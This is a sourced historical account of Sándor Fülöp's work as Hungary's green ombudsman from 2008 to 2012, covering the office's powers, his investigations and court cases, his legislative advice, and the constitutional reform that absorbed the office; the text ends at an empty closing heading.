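# Sándor Fülöp as Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations, 2008–2012

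## How the office was created and what the law allowed it to do

Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, became Hungary's first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in May 2008. The Commissioner was an independent ombudsman for the environment, whom Hungarians also called the green ombudsman. Parliament elected Fülöp for six years, but the office lost its independence on 1 January 2012 and he resigned later that year.

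An ombudsman is an official whom a parliament elects to investigate complaints against public authorities and recommend remedies. Ombudsmen can rarely compel anyone to act, and rely mostly on access to files, reasoned argument and publicity. Hungary wrote the institution into its constitution in 1989, during the change of regime, passed a law on it in 1993 and elected its first ombudsmen in 1995. According to the Parliamentary Commissioners' Office's *The Hungarian Ombudsman Institution* (2008), the 1993 bill was recommended to MPs as a way to help replace an administration "merely representing power" with one that served the public. That law, the Hungarian Parliament's *Act LIX of 1993 on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights* (1993), is known as the Ombudsman Act. A 2007 amendment added the Commissioner for Future Generations.

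### The right to a healthy environment

Under the constitution in force until the end of 2011, the republic "acknowledges and enforces everyone's right to a healthy environment". Tóth Ambrusné, a legal adviser in Fülöp's office, pointed out in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (2010) that the constitution did not mention future generations. By her account, the Constitutional Court linked them to this right. In decision 64/1991, the Court held that the right to life and human dignity obliges the state to use institutions to protect the living conditions of future generations. In decision 28/1994, it held that the state may not let the environment deteriorate, or even allow the risk of deterioration.

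The *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (Office of the Parliamentary Commissioners of Hungary, 2010) sets out the non-derogation principle, under which the state may not lower the level of environmental protection already reached unless another constitutional right or value makes this unavoidable. The principle rests on the right to a healthy environment, which forms part of the right to life. The state may therefore restrict that right only as far as the protection of other fundamental rights requires, and weakening the existing rules counts as a restriction. Because the principle takes the current level of protection as the minimum, rather than a fixed standard for air or water quality, the Commissioner could test a draft law or a town plan fairly simply by comparing it with the rule it would replace.

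Fülöp (2011), in *Beszámoló a jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának 2010. évi tevékenységéről*, his report on the year 2010, argued that the rulings ultimately obliged parliament to create the office, because natural assets are finite and their loss is irreversible, so declaring a right to them is not enough. That is the office's own interpretation, and the idea of a green ombudsman is older than either ruling. Fülöp cited minutes from September 1989 of the Opposition Round Table, the body in which opposition groups coordinated their demands that year. Its members agreed that separate ombudsmen for data protection, minorities and the environment might be justified. Parliament later created the first two. The drafters of the 1995 environment act considered a green ombudsman but left it out, according to slides that Baranyai (2008), an official of the new office, presented at the OECD.

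### The campaign and the election

The civic group Protect the Future (Védegylet) revived the idea around 2000. For about six years it practised the commissioner's role by collecting environmental complaints from around the country and publishing a volume of them each year. In 2001 it drafted a bill with the help of two legal scholars, Boldizsár Nagy and László Sólyom. Sólyom had presided over the Constitutional Court when it gave both rulings. Two MPs, Katalin Szili and Gyula Hegyi, submitted the bill and two committees discussed it, but it failed because the main opposition party withheld its support. A second attempt, in the election year of 2006, passed the committees, but then the parliamentary term ended.

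Tóth Ambrusné's account of what changed in 2007 rests on an interview with Benedek Jávor, a former member of Protect the Future, so it is the campaigners' version. The group concluded that it needed all five parliamentary parties and won them over with different arguments. The Alliance of Free Democrats wanted a cheap state and would not pay for an extra institution, so the group proposed abolishing the post of deputy civil rights commissioner to make room. The main opposition party liked the strong powers to investigate state authorities. The governing party could hardly oppose a bill that its own MPs had first submitted. Tóth Ambrusné suggested that all the parties also wanted some relief from the tension that followed the leak of a speech by the prime minister about withholding budget information before the election. Protect the Future called a press conference straight after the round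 table at which the parties agreed, and after that they could not easily back out. Baranyai's slides attribute the new office to an intellectual movement rather than deliberate government policy.

Parliament passed the amendment almost unanimously between 22 and 30 November 2007. Fülöp's reports also give November, while Tóth Ambrusné gives December. The text for the final vote, the Hungarian Parliament's *Az állampolgári jogok országgyűlési biztosáról szóló 1993. évi LIX. törvény módosításáról* (2007), lists sponsors from all five parties and has a filing stamp of 22 November. Under its closing provisions, the amendment took effect the day after promulgation. The Parliamentary Commissioners' Office's *Annual Report Hungary 2007* gives that day as 1 December, so the vote took place by 30 November.

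Filling the post took another six months. The President of the Republic nominates an ombudsman and parliament elects one by a two-thirds majority. Sólyom, who had since become President, nominated candidates without consulting the parties, which gave this as their reason for voting down the first three nominations. Two of the unsuccessful nominees had the human rights committee's support. It backed Boldizsár Nagy by 16 votes to none on 12 December (Hungarian Parliament, *Állásfoglalása az állampolgári jogok országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról*, 2007) and Ágnes Bogdányiné Mészáros in the spring by 10 votes to 2, with 7 abstentions (Hungarian Parliament, *Állásfoglalása a jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról*, 2008).

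Parliament elected Fülöp on 26 May 2008, on the fourth nomination. The office's English summary and Gosseries (2008), a newspaper article from that June, give this date, but a footnote in Fülöp's own first report gives 27 May. He had directed the Environmental Management and Law Association, a Hungarian public-interest law organisation, and had sat on the committee that reviews compliance with the Aarhus Convention, the treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to justice.

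Fülöp answered only to parliament, which could remove him only by a two-thirds vote and on narrow grounds. His term was two years longer than the electoral cycle, and he could stay in the post even if parliament did not approve his annual report.

### One complaint from start to finish

Anyone could complain to the Commissioner free of charge and ask him to keep their name secret. He could also investigate without a complaint (ex officio). The subject had to be an impropriety, which the Ombudsman Act defined as an act or omission that violated a fundamental right or directly endangered one. Fülöp (2010) explained in *A jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának beszámolója 2008–2009* that an ombudsman could find an impropriety even in a measure that was lawful under the rules in force.

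Complainants first had to exhaust any administrative appeals open to them. If a final administrative decision had closed the matter, they had to complain within a year of receiving it. The Commissioner could not investigate once someone had asked a court to review the decision, or once a court had given final judgment. A resident who challenged a permit in court therefore gave up the investigation, though the Commissioner might still join the lawsuit.

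Under the office's internal Rules of Investigation, staff first established that the case fell within the Commissioner's competence, then wrote an investigation plan and assembled a team of lawyers and a scientist from the relevant field, such as a biologist or an environmental engineer. The team could question officials, demand documents and request information from anyone, including private companies. Official and business secrecy did not limit these powers, but the Commissioner had to keep the secrets confidential. He could enter any property without a court's permission if an activity there threatened irreversible environmental damage and he could not get the facts another way. If an owner or official refused, he had to apply to the Municipal Court of Budapest, which ruled within eight days and whose ruling could not be appealed.

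The team then drafted a statement (állásfoglalás), the reasoned document that closes an investigation, and sent it for comment to every interested party, including the authority, the municipality and civic groups. The final version set out the findings and any measures the Commissioner chose to take. Circulating drafts was the office's own practice. In his report on 2010, Fülöp conceded that many environmental specialists wanted a louder and more active office. Because of its method, he wrote, the office mostly could not react at once when a controversy broke out, and generally did not want to.

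The recommendations in the Commissioner's statements were not binding. The addressee had to reply on the merits within 30 days but could refuse to comply. The Commissioner could then take the case to parliament in his annual report, or earlier if the impropriety was especially grave or affected many people. His internal rules required staff to check whether addressees had done what they promised.

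### What he could order and what he could only request

Tóth Ambrusné separated these "soft" recommendations from "measures of direct legal effect", which she said included steps to suspend official decisions and to stop harmful activities. The office's English summary goes further and lists "suspending the execution of administrative resolutions" among the measures the Commissioner was entitled to carry out. The Ombudsman Act gives him no such power. Its sections 27/C to 27/F work as follows.

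| Situation | What the Commissioner could do | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| A person or company is unlawfully harming the environment (27/C) | Call on it to stop and to restore the earlier condition; it had to report its measures within 30 days, or within 5 if he asked | A court, if he found the response unsatisfactory and applied for a ban |
| An authority ought to step in (27/D) | Call on the authority to act, and turn to its supervisory body if necessary | The authority or its supervisor |
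| A decision is open to appeal, but the authority has ordered its immediate execution (27/E) | Ask for suspension, if he considered the decision unlawful and the damage irreparable | The authority that took the decision |
| A decision is final, and no court has reviewed it (27/F) | Require a supervisory review and request suspension | The supervisory body; if it disagreed or missed its deadline, he could ask a court to review the decision |
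| A decision is final, and the authority has no supervisor (27/F) | Apply for judicial review and request suspension | A court |

The Commissioner could not halt a factory or freeze a building permit on his own authority, but he could start procedures that others then had to finish. When he made a request under section 27/F, the supervisory body had to carry out the review and decide within 30 days, or at its next sitting if it was a collective body. If it disagreed with him, he had another 30 days to go to court. In this limited sense, the measures had direct legal effect. The English translation of the Act lists prevention and restoration as the remedies a court could impose on a polluter, and the Hungarian bill adds compensation.

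Under section 27/F, the Commissioner had to request suspension of a decision within 30 days of learning of it, and no later than 180 days after it became final. An authority had at least 15 days to answer a request for information, so he would often have had to request suspension on a first impression, long before his staff could circulate a draft statement. A resident who complained in the second half of the one-year period could still get a statement, but it was too late for the Commissioner to request suspension under this section.

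### Lawsuits, draft laws and parliament

The Commissioner could not investigate cases that were before a court, but he could intervene in a lawsuit in which a court was reviewing an administrative decision about the environment. He could also start proceedings himself, against a polluter under section 27/C and against a final decision under section 27/F. If polluters damaged state or municipal property and its manager failed to claim damages within 60 days of the Commissioner's call to do so, section 27/B let the Commissioner claim them for the public budget. In his first report, Fülöp interpreted this clause as also letting him intervene in civil suits over environmental damage, although the Act mentions intervention only in connection with judicial review. He added that many complainants asked him to join their lawsuits and that he could seldom agree, because the legislature had meant these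 powers for exceptional cases.

Section 27/B also required him to give an opinion on draft laws and other government proposals in his field, and allowed him to propose legislation. He was to comment on environmental treaties and help form Hungary's positions in the European Union. But the section set no deadline for ministries to send him drafts, and no consequence if they did not. The Act was stricter about public hearings, whose organisers had to notify him.

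The Commissioner had the right to see and comment on municipalities' long-term development plans and their spatial plans, which set binding rules on what may be built where. This was new for an ombudsman, because local councils adopt spatial plans as decrees. The Commissioner was therefore examining legislation, while ombudsmen traditionally examine the conduct of officials.

Fülöp's right to speak in plenary sittings of parliament came from its standing orders, which list the ombudsman alongside the President, ministers and the chief prosecutor. Under section 22 of the Ombudsman Act he could petition the Constitutional Court to review a law already in force, to check a law against an international agreement, to establish that the legislature had unconstitutionally failed to act, or to interpret the constitution. The section did not let him petition the Court on the ground that a ministry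 had neglected his comments on a draft, although Tóth Ambrusné wrote that he could. He would have had to wait until the law was in force and then argue that it was unconstitutional.

### Beside the other ombudsmen, and beside the original plan

Hungary had three other ombudsmen at the time, for civil rights, for data protection and freedom of information, and for national and ethnic minorities. They too could investigate, recommend, propose legislation, address parliament and petition the Constitutional Court. The amendment gave the Commissioner powers that the Act's general rules did not give them. He could act directly against private polluters, start lawsuits or intervene in them, and force a supervisory review, and he had a right to comment on municipal plans. He could also name polluters publicly, even if this revealed business secrets. Tóth Ambrusné reported that the official reasoning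 for the amendment was that delay or illegality in environmental cases often causes irreversible damage. She concluded that the Commissioner's powers set him apart from the other three. That holds for the Ombudsman Act, but the Act also allowed separate laws to set different rules for the specialised ombudsmen, and data protection had its own statute from 1992.

By her account, 85 percent of the powers Protect the Future proposed survived the negotiations. The figure is hard to check and probably overstates the group's success, because the largest cut was to the subjects the office could cover. Fülöp recalled that earlier drafts would have extended the office to aspects of education, health care and pensions, all fields in which one generation can burden the next. Parliament kept the name but limited the mandate to the environment. Apart from the Commissioner's title, the chapter that created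 the post mentions future generations once, in the clause on municipal plans. Fülöp's office relied on another phrase, the duty to monitor laws "ensuring the sustainability" of the environment, to justify commenting on the state budget, transport subsidies and schooling.

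## Investigations and court cases

In his report on 2010, Fülöp wrote that he went to court only when a case raised a question of legal principle or when something especially important was at risk, such as a city's drinking water. By the end of that year he had intervened in four suits over administrative decisions and in one civil suit, and had started one suit himself. His total of six counts the two suits over a bog at Dunakeszi as one. Nearly all the detail on these cases, and on his investigations, comes from his office's own reports, so the views of the authorities and companies on the other side are mostly missing.

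### Lawsuits

The defence ministry wanted to build a NATO radar on Tubes, a hill above the southern city of Pécs. Before Fülöp's office opened, the city council and several civic groups, who feared the radar's radiation, challenged the building permit in court. Fülöp intervened on their side, pointing out that the site lay in the protection zone of a karst source that supplied drinking water to Pécs, a city of about 160,000 people. His staff argued that sewers could not reach the site, that the radar station would have to store substances dangerous to the source, and that the builders would have to blast the rock. The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that a special military regulation allowing exceptions from building rules also overrode the rules on protecting water sources.

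The office's reports differ on Fülöp's part in what followed. In his first report, dated February 2010, Fülöp wrote that he was asking the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review. In July, the Office of the Parliamentary Commissioners of Hungary wrote in its English summary that it had initiated the review, and that the Supreme Court had accepted its claim and annulled the permit. In his report on 2010, Fülöp listed himself only as an intervener and noted that the Supreme Court's reasoning matched his in several respects. These accounts are compatible, since he supported the plaintiffs in the original suit and asked for the review after they lost. Others may also have asked for it, which would explain the more modest wording of the later report.

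The ministry could still have applied for a new permit, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not be built on Tubes. The ruling was probably not the only reason, since the ministry had already dropped the plan once during the lawsuit and then revived it, and the city had closed the road up the hill.

The Borsod metal works, in the Sajó valley in the north-east, recycled iron-rich waste, some of it hazardous. Its heavy brownish smoke and stench spread over the nearby village. A local environmental association challenged the plant's environmental permit in one suit and sought a ban in the civil courts in another, and Fülöp joined both at its request. The dispute set the need to recycle hazardous waste against the need for clean air. Fülöp argued that a useful purpose did not excuse a plant from the rules on air pollution. The court of first instance banned the plant from operating,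 and workers who feared for their jobs demonstrated. The county court upheld the ban on partly different grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 16 December 2010.

The Supreme Court rejected the company's objections that only the environmental authority could ban an activity because of its smell and that nobody had produced reliable measurements. Hungarian law set no limit value for odours and prohibited them as soon as they disturbed residents. A court could therefore treat the stench mainly as a question of fact and decide on the evidence it had, without an expert. The ban covered only the technology then in use, so the company could still operate with a cleaner one. Of all the cases Fülöp joined, this one was probably the most useful to other complainants, because smell was among the most common complaints his office received and among the hardest to measure.

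At Dunakeszi, just north of Budapest, Fülöp ended up defending the authority he had first opposed. A shopping centre's planned expansion included a car park that threatened part of a bog. The law protected every bog automatically, but in practice the protection depended on the environmental authorities establishing where the bog lay. In 2009 the national environmental inspectorate decided that the plots were not legally a bog. Civic groups sued, and Fülöp joined them. He argued that the inspectorate had relied on an expert who misread the law by requiring a site to meet all of several conditions, when it had to meet only one.

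The inspectorate then withdrew its decision and ordered a new procedure, which Fülöp attributed partly to his arguments. The town council and the developer, Immochan, sued over the withdrawal, and Fülöp intervened on the inspectorate's side at its request. He also petitioned the Constitutional Court against the town's spatial plan, which had zoned the bog for business use.

He had less success at Nagymányok, where a company wanted to open a coal mine close to protected parts of the Mecsek hills. The national inspectorate had annulled the first permit in 2008 because nobody had properly assessed the effect on wildlife. According to Fülöp, the second application still had gaps, but the inspectorate approved it. A local association sued, and the court told it to deposit 15 million forints, roughly €55,000 at the time, towards the fees of court-appointed experts. Fülöp argued that the association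 had already shown that the inspectorate's fact-finding was inadequate, so the inspectorate now had to prove its case. He also argued that such a high deposit breached the Aarhus Convention, which requires affordable access to justice. The court disagreed. The association could not pay, and the court dismissed its claim for lack of proof. Fülöp asked the Supreme Court to review the judgment, and in March 2011 he was still waiting for an answer.

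The only suit he started himself concerned a 50-megawatt straw-fired power plant at Szerencs. In February 2010 he reported that he had not yet used his right to sue, but he had filed this suit by July. His investigation had found that the town council planned the site without a strategic environmental assessment, which examines the effects of a plan before anyone applies to build. The inspectorate had not analysed the plant's energy efficiency or considered whether it could supply heat as well as electricity. The plant also conflicted with the management plan for the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site that includes Szerencs. Fülöp lost the case, though the plant's backers later seemed to withdraw.

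The dispute had a more lasting effect on legislation. Fülöp had recommended rules on management plans and the bodies responsible for them, and the culture ministry took the unusual step of involving his office in drafting a World Heritage bill from the concept stage. Under the bill, the government would issue each site's management plan as a decree, which the authorities would have to enforce. Such a rule would have strengthened his objection at Szerencs. Parliament passed the World Heritage Act in 2011. The ministry's preparatory papers referred to his statement on Szerencs and to another on demolitions in Budapest's old Jewish quarter. His office believed the second statement had done much to speed up the drafting.

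### A request to suspend

In 2009 the state's asset management company, which owned Hungary's regional waterworks on the state's behalf, planned to reorganise four of them by introducing a new management structure and transferring a large part of one company's service area to another. Several people complained to Fülöp. Some doubted that the change was necessary, and others raised wider worries about the drinking water supply. He wrote to the company and to the National Asset Management Council, asking them to suspend the decision until he had finished his investigation.

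The company sent a long legal reply that disputed Fülöp's competence and his right to investigate, and did not discuss the merits. The objection had some basis, because the suspension clauses of the Ombudsman Act dealt with decisions by authorities, and this was an owner's decision about its own companies. Fülöp answered that water is an element of the environment under the environment act, that the waterworks extract it, and that a strategic decision about how they operate therefore affects the protection of water sources. This is a good argument for his right to investigate but a weaker one for a power to have the decision suspended, so his request is best understood as an appeal to the company's caution.

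The company eventually gave up this reorganisation, and Fülöp credited his investigation. The English summary mentions no other case in which he asked for a suspension, and the short time limits may be part of the reason.

### Recommendations on spatial plans

By early 2010 Fülöp had used his right to examine spatial plans in more than 30 cases. He considered these plans the root of most local environmental disputes, because once a plan allowed a development the authorities issued the permits almost automatically. He also noticed that the investor often paid for a change to the plan, so the main decisions had usually been made before consultation started.

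The council of Budapest's District XV wanted to allow denser building on a former railway estate beside a main road into the city. Noise and air pollution there were already close to the legal limits. Fülöp concluded in his statement that a plan could not include developments that would increase them. The council agreed to carry out a strategic environmental assessment and then reconsider the plan. Fülöp acknowledged that a local civic group, which had taken part in the planning throughout, contributed a good deal to this result.

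The old Jewish quarter, in District VII, lies in the buffer zone of a World Heritage site. The district council split its plan for the quarter into two phases. The first did practically nothing to prevent the demolition of important buildings. Protection would follow only in a second phase, which the plan did not define, and by then there might have been little left to protect. Fülöp concluded that the council could not split the plan in this way. The city of Budapest accepted part of his statement, but the district council, which had more direct control over the plan, rejected it. Local campaigners later used his arguments in disputes over individual building permits and in the lawsuits that followed.

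At Páty, west of Budapest, the council backed a golf course with 1,400 to 1,600 homes, enough by Fülöp's estimate to double the population. He found that the project contradicted the binding regional plan parliament had enacted for the Budapest area, would increase traffic, and had to take account of water protection. The council refused to follow his recommendations, and he petitioned the Constitutional Court. He also reported that his measures had kept the new planning rules from coming into force. That seems inconsistent with a petition against existing rules, but the project rested on planning decisions from both 2006 and 2010, so he may have meant only the later ones.

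Fülöp's investigation at Üllő, another town near the capital, exposed weaknesses in the regional plan itself. While parliament was debating the plan, an amendment by a single MP reclassified about 300 hectares around the town, although no properly adopted local plan supported the change. Fülöp recommended a moratorium on local rezoning whenever a regional plan was under revision, because councils otherwise had a strong reason to designate building land before the new limits took effect.

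Other councils gave way more easily. Piliscsaba ordered a review of a plan that would have let a developer bottle karst water from an area where the water balance was already negative. Pilisszentkereszt did not carry out the changes he had criticised at Dobogókő, a nearby hill resort. At Budaörs, construction on dry grassland home to a rare bush-cricket did not go ahead, at least for the time being. Fülöp's office did not uphold every complaint. When the mayor of Csömör objected that a forester was felling trees in the growing season, the staff found that some evergreens have to be thinned at that time of year and that the authorities had acted lawfully.

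### Noise, smoke and public events

In some noise cases, Fülöp faulted the rules rather than the officials who applied them. In Veszprém and in Budapest's District XXII, noise exceeded the health limit by less than 10 decibels, and the environmental authorities could act only above that margin. Fülöp concluded that this violated the right to a healthy environment, and he used the two cases in a nationwide investigation of the law on noise.

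In Mohács, the rules allowed the authorities to act against a fibreboard factory that broke the limits, but for years they had done nothing effective. After Fülöp's statement, they began to take measurements and promised to act on the results. In Debrecen, the council had been letting organisers hold events in public places under a contract with the council as owner, instead of an official permit, so neighbours could not take part in the procedure or appeal. The mayor accepted Fülöp's criticism and thanked him for it.

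Residents complained about the noise, temporary grandstands and risk of accidents at the Red Bull Air Race, in which stunt aircraft flew a course in Budapest. They also complained that nobody had informed them. According to Fülöp's 2010 statement, the organiser applied to the aviation authority for a permit ten days before the event. The authority granted the permit but backdated it by one day, which meant that the organiser had no permit while the pilots practised. The permit was presumably for an earlier race, because the race planned for 2010 did not take place.

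Fülöp found the backdated permit unlawful, but he could not cancel it or ban the race. He recommended that the government write detailed rules for civilian air shows, covering safety, responsibility and which authorities had to take part in the procedure. He noted in his report that the race did not take place after his statement, but he did not say that the statement had stopped it.

He found a similar problem with the Central Europe Rally, known as the "Hungarian Dakar". Its organiser had no final permit while the cars were racing, and Fülöp thought the inspectorate should have banned the race immediately. In both cases he argued that organisers who announce a large event and then apply for a permit at the last moment put pressure on the authority and should bear the risk of a late decision. At the Hungaroring, the motor racing circuit near Budapest, the inspectorate had exempted the Formula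 1 Grand Prix and one other event from the noise limits. Fülöp found no rule that allowed this.

Fülöp's statement on smog alerts had an effect even though the mayor of Budapest rejected it. In January 2009 the mayor ordered an alert that banned some traffic, then declared that nobody could punish drivers who ignored it. Fülöp listed the penalties that he thought already applied. The mayor disagreed with his reading of the law but asked for a change to the act on minor offences, which then gained a specific rule on smog alerts. When smog threatened again the following winter, the mayor asked Fülöp's office for legal advice beforehand.

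The office also counted modest outcomes as results. In Békéscsaba, the food safety authority had not told a resident that a neighbour had registered a meat-smoking business, so the resident could not appeal. After Fülöp circulated his draft statement, the authority sent the notice and the resident appealed. The higher authority considered the appeal but let the smokehouse stay. Fülöp had asked only that the resident have the chance to appeal.

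### The red sludge disaster and the nuclear waste store

On 4 October 2010 a waste reservoir dam broke at an alumina plant near Ajka, in western Hungary. Caustic red sludge flooded the villages below and killed ten people. Fülöp issued two statements on the disaster in 2011, the first on building permits and inspections. Five kinds of authority had each left the dam's safety to the others. He wrote that over the previous decade none of the sectors involved had tried to establish its responsibilities and then carry them out in full.

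The second statement identified a gap between the legal definitions of waste and of hazardous material. In most cases Fülöp could tell a particular council or inspectorate what it had done wrong and what to do next. The failure described in the statements was harder to correct, because each authority could say another was responsible, and the remedy required new rules on who had to supervise what. Fülöp called for building, water, mining and disaster authorities to treat environmental safety as part of their own work, instead of leaving it to the environmental inspectorates.

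Fülöp also investigated how the authorities had licensed the nuclear waste store at Bátaapáti, in southern Hungary. He did not receive all the files he was entitled to see, as also happened in his inquiry into revenue from emission quotas. The Bátaapáti inquiry took between two and a half and three years, more than half his time in office.

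## Advice on laws and the end of the independent office

Many of the faults Fülöp found in his investigations were in the law, which only a ministry or parliament could correct. Between late 2008 and the end of 2009, his office received 119 initiatives from the government, took part in 81 consultations on draft laws and proposed 17 new laws or amendments. The Office of the Parliamentary Commissioners of Hungary, which published these figures, also said that he had improved at least two dozen important environmental laws, but did not explain how it counted them. Tóth Ambrusné wrote in 2010 that he had presented most of his substantial proposals to parliamentary committees but had not yet spoken in a plenary sitting.

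In his report on 2010, Fülöp wrote that he had made several dozen legislative proposals since the office opened. He also wrote that ministries had consulted him on rather few drafts in 2010, the year the government changed. The drafts he saw dealt with waste, air quality, land use around Budapest and disaster protection.

The same report lists 16 problems in environmental law that needed a legislative solution. The ministry had accepted one proposal, which let environmental inspectorates set odour limits for individual businesses. The government had started work on four other problems, including ones in mining law and land registry fees. Four proposals had received no reply, including rules for air shows and a ban on placing schools in polluted locations. Fülöp referred everything unresolved to parliament. He had chosen these problems because they were mostly still open, so the list is a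 poor measure of his overall success rate, but it suggests that ministries could ignore a recommendation with little consequence.

### Where lawmakers followed him

Fülöp's most important success concerned a draft amendment to the Act on Administrative Procedure, the general code for how authorities handle cases. The amendment would have let environmental groups appeal or go to court only if they had taken part in the whole first-instance procedure. His office expected this seemingly minor change to reduce the groups' participation to almost nothing. He opposed it together with the President of the Republic, parliament's environment committee, the other three ombudsmen and the environmental groups.

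The final Act dropped the restriction as a general rule but allowed other laws to impose it, and bills on road traffic, railways and hunting then did. After negotiations with the justice ministry, Fülöp obtained confirmation that the restriction would apply only to groups that had been officially summoned to take part and had failed to. He had therefore only limited the damage, and because he had so many allies, his own share in the result is hard to determine.

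His influence is easier to trace in the Forest Act. The ministry responsible did not send him the bill, so he gave his opinion when parliament was already debating it. He welcomed parts of the bill but warned that it relaxed the rules on forest management and weakened the nature protection authorities. According to Tóth Ambrusné, several MPs then submitted amendments identical to his comments. The bill gained guarantees on public participation and on forestry permits in nature reserves.

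Tóth Ambrusné also counted state funding for agricultural gene banks, which preserve old crop varieties, as a success. Fülöp had written to the agriculture minister and parliament about the risks of underfunding and privatisation. Yet his office complained in the same year that the budget for this work kept shrinking and that the gene banks had suffered serious damage. He probably helped preserve some state funding, but not enough.

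In 2010 he investigated a gene bank at Érd, near Budapest, which had an irreplaceable orchard of cherries, apricots and other stone fruit. He called for a national conservation programme, and the government began discussing one. He later told MPs how a fruit variety was lost when the state gene bank had only two trees of it. Waterlogging killed one in spring and lightning struck the other in summer, according to committee minutes of 22 May 2012 (Országgyűlés, 2012).

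A smaller success came from a complaint about an office park in Budapest's District IX. The authority had charged such a high fee for an appeal that residents could hardly take part. Fülöp considered this a breach of the Aarhus Convention, and the environment ministry agreed and began changing its decree on fees.

### Where they did not

Operators that used thermal water for energy had to pump it back underground. An amendment to the Act on Water Management allowed the authority to exempt them, which Fülöp called a major step back. The environment committee supported him unanimously, and President Sólyom vetoed the amendment. The veto only returned the bill to parliament, which passed it anyway.

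Fülöp argued that the payments offered under a law on flood reservoirs in the Tisza valley would not persuade farmers to change how they used land inside the reservoirs. The committee again supported him unanimously, and parliament passed its amendment. A last-minute motion then allowed support for harmful practices to continue for a transitional period. The committee was his most reliable ally in parliament, but it could not hold a majority against the motion.

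Fülöp failed more clearly to influence the 2010 state budget. He wanted the government to phase out subsidies for heavily polluting activities, lower taxes on labour and pay for energy-saving renovation of buildings. He argued that this required no new spending commitments or additional public debt. He issued a statement, wrote to the prime minister and organised a conference on greening the budget with the British embassy and the Hungarian Economic Society. By Tóth Ambrusné's account, these efforts had no effect on the budget that parliament adopted. The government ignored most of his advice and cut domestic farm and rural subsidies further.

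The ministries accepted Fülöp's legal or technical corrections on environmental product charges and on rules that replaced permits with simple notifications, but they did not change the underlying policy. He also objected repeatedly to the 10-decibel margin in the noise rules, but it was still in force in May 2012.

Fülöp also complained that he sometimes received drafts too late to contribute substantially, and sometimes learned of them only informally. He was never able to perform his duty of helping to form Hungary's negotiating positions in the European Union, because the government did not give him the documents he needed. Tóth Ambrusné estimated that 80 to 90 percent of Hungarian environmental law came from the EU. By the time such a law reached Fülöp as a Hungarian draft, ministers had already settled most of its content in Brussels.

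### Petitions to the Constitutional Court

Fülöp applied the non-derogation principle directly in his petition on festival noise. Festival organisers had found the noise limits too burdensome, and the government relaxed them. Fülöp asked the Court to annul the new rules, arguing that nothing justified the change.

The number of petitions he filed is uncertain. Tóth Ambrusné counted one by the end of 2009 and four more in preparation. In July 2010 the Office of the Parliamentary Commissioners of Hungary said that the festival rules, the Tisza valley law and the restrictions on environmental groups were already before the Court. In his overview of 2010, however, Fülöp named only the festival rules and the spatial plans of Páty and Dunakeszi. Some of the petitions reported earlier may have been planned but not yet filed.

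That overview, dated March 2011, mentions no ruling on any of the three. In May 2012 he told MPs that the law still did not make clear what counted as an event in a public place, and again mentioned no decision by the Court. The petitions therefore appear not to have changed the law by the time his independent office closed.

### The money from emission quotas

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that emitted less than its limit could sell its unused quotas. Hungary committed to spending the income on new, additional investments that would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. It did this through the Green Investment Scheme, which Fülöp investigated.

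The government treated the income it had collected in 2008 as a leftover balance to improve the budget figures, so the money was not available for climate projects until 2010. The minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office did not hand over the documents Fülöp needed, despite repeated requests. Fülöp considered this a breach of the Ombudsman Act.

He concluded that the delay was an impropriety and might have cost the country significant income. He also objected to using the money to top up a programme for renovating prefabricated housing blocks. In his view, this did not meet the scheme's legal criteria and limited the benefit to one activity and one group of recipients. He recommended changing the rules and passing a law to create a separate state fund for climate protection.

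His office then opened a follow-up inquiry into whether the environment ministry had corrected the faults. Imre Szabó, who had been environment minister during the original inquiry and was now an opposition MP, later asked Fülöp to examine the new government's handling of the quotas as well. Fülöp opened that investigation but had not finished it when his office lost its independence.

The affair exposed a weakness in Fülöp's strong right to see documents. Tóth Ambrusné said that when an authority withheld files, his most effective tool was to mention going to court. But Fülöp told the committee in 2012 that, as far as he knew, no ombudsman had ever taken such a dispute to court.

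### A new constitution

In April 2010 the Fidesz party and its Christian Democrat ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution on their own. A parliamentary committee invited state bodies to submit proposals, and Fülöp replied on 30 September.

He wanted the constitution to protect the interests of future generations, which the constitutions of eight other EU countries already mentioned, and to state the non-derogation principle. He also asked for it to include the precautionary principle, the polluter-pays principle, and a public right to take part in environmental decisions. He thought the right to a healthy environment should prevail when it conflicted with another fundamental right, because destroying finite natural goods eventually undermines the other rights too. In a later submission, he proposed that drinking water, farmland and genetic diversity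 should count as national assets, which the state must manage with future generations in mind.

The committee was also considering replacing the separate ombudsmen with one general commissioner and specialised deputies. Fülöp, who opposed the change, described and answered the government's case in his report on 2010 without naming the people who made it. By his account, supporters feared "ombudsman inflation", in which several commissioners compete for the attention of the press, lawmakers and authorities and each loses prestige. They also expected a single office to coordinate its work better and cost less.

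Fülöp accepted that too many ombudsmen could weaken the institution, but did not think four were too many. He agreed that they should cooperate more closely and not contradict one another, but thought they could achieve this by organising their work, without a new constitutional structure. On cost, he replied that a merged office would need the same staff and money to maintain the same level of protection. This was a good answer, because it meant that any large saving would reduce that protection.

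His main objection was that the proposed system would let a general commissioner, chosen for qualities other than environmental expertise, overrule the specialist deputy. He thought that environmental cases needed a specialist's judgement because a single case could involve water management, construction, public health and planning. The deputy might still have the expertise and a public profile, but would in practice work under instruction. Fülöp wrote that it would be a serious contradiction to strengthen the constitutional rules on the environment while weakening the institution that protected them.

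The governing parties' draft followed on 9 March 2011, and Fülöp protested on 13 March. Parliament adopted the Fundamental Law on 18 April. It obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources, including farmland, forests, water and biodiversity, for future generations. It retains the right to a healthy environment and requires polluters to restore the damage or pay for it. It does not expressly include the non-derogation principle, the precautionary principle or a right to take part in environmental decisions.

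On 25 April, the day the President signed the Fundamental Law, Fülöp's office issued a statement welcoming its passages on future generations. He later told MPs that his staff had helped to draft them, partly on request and partly by supplying wording that went into the constitution. The passages overlap with his earlier proposals, which makes this plausible. But the same constitution replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, creating the contradiction he had warned of.

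### From commissioner to deputy

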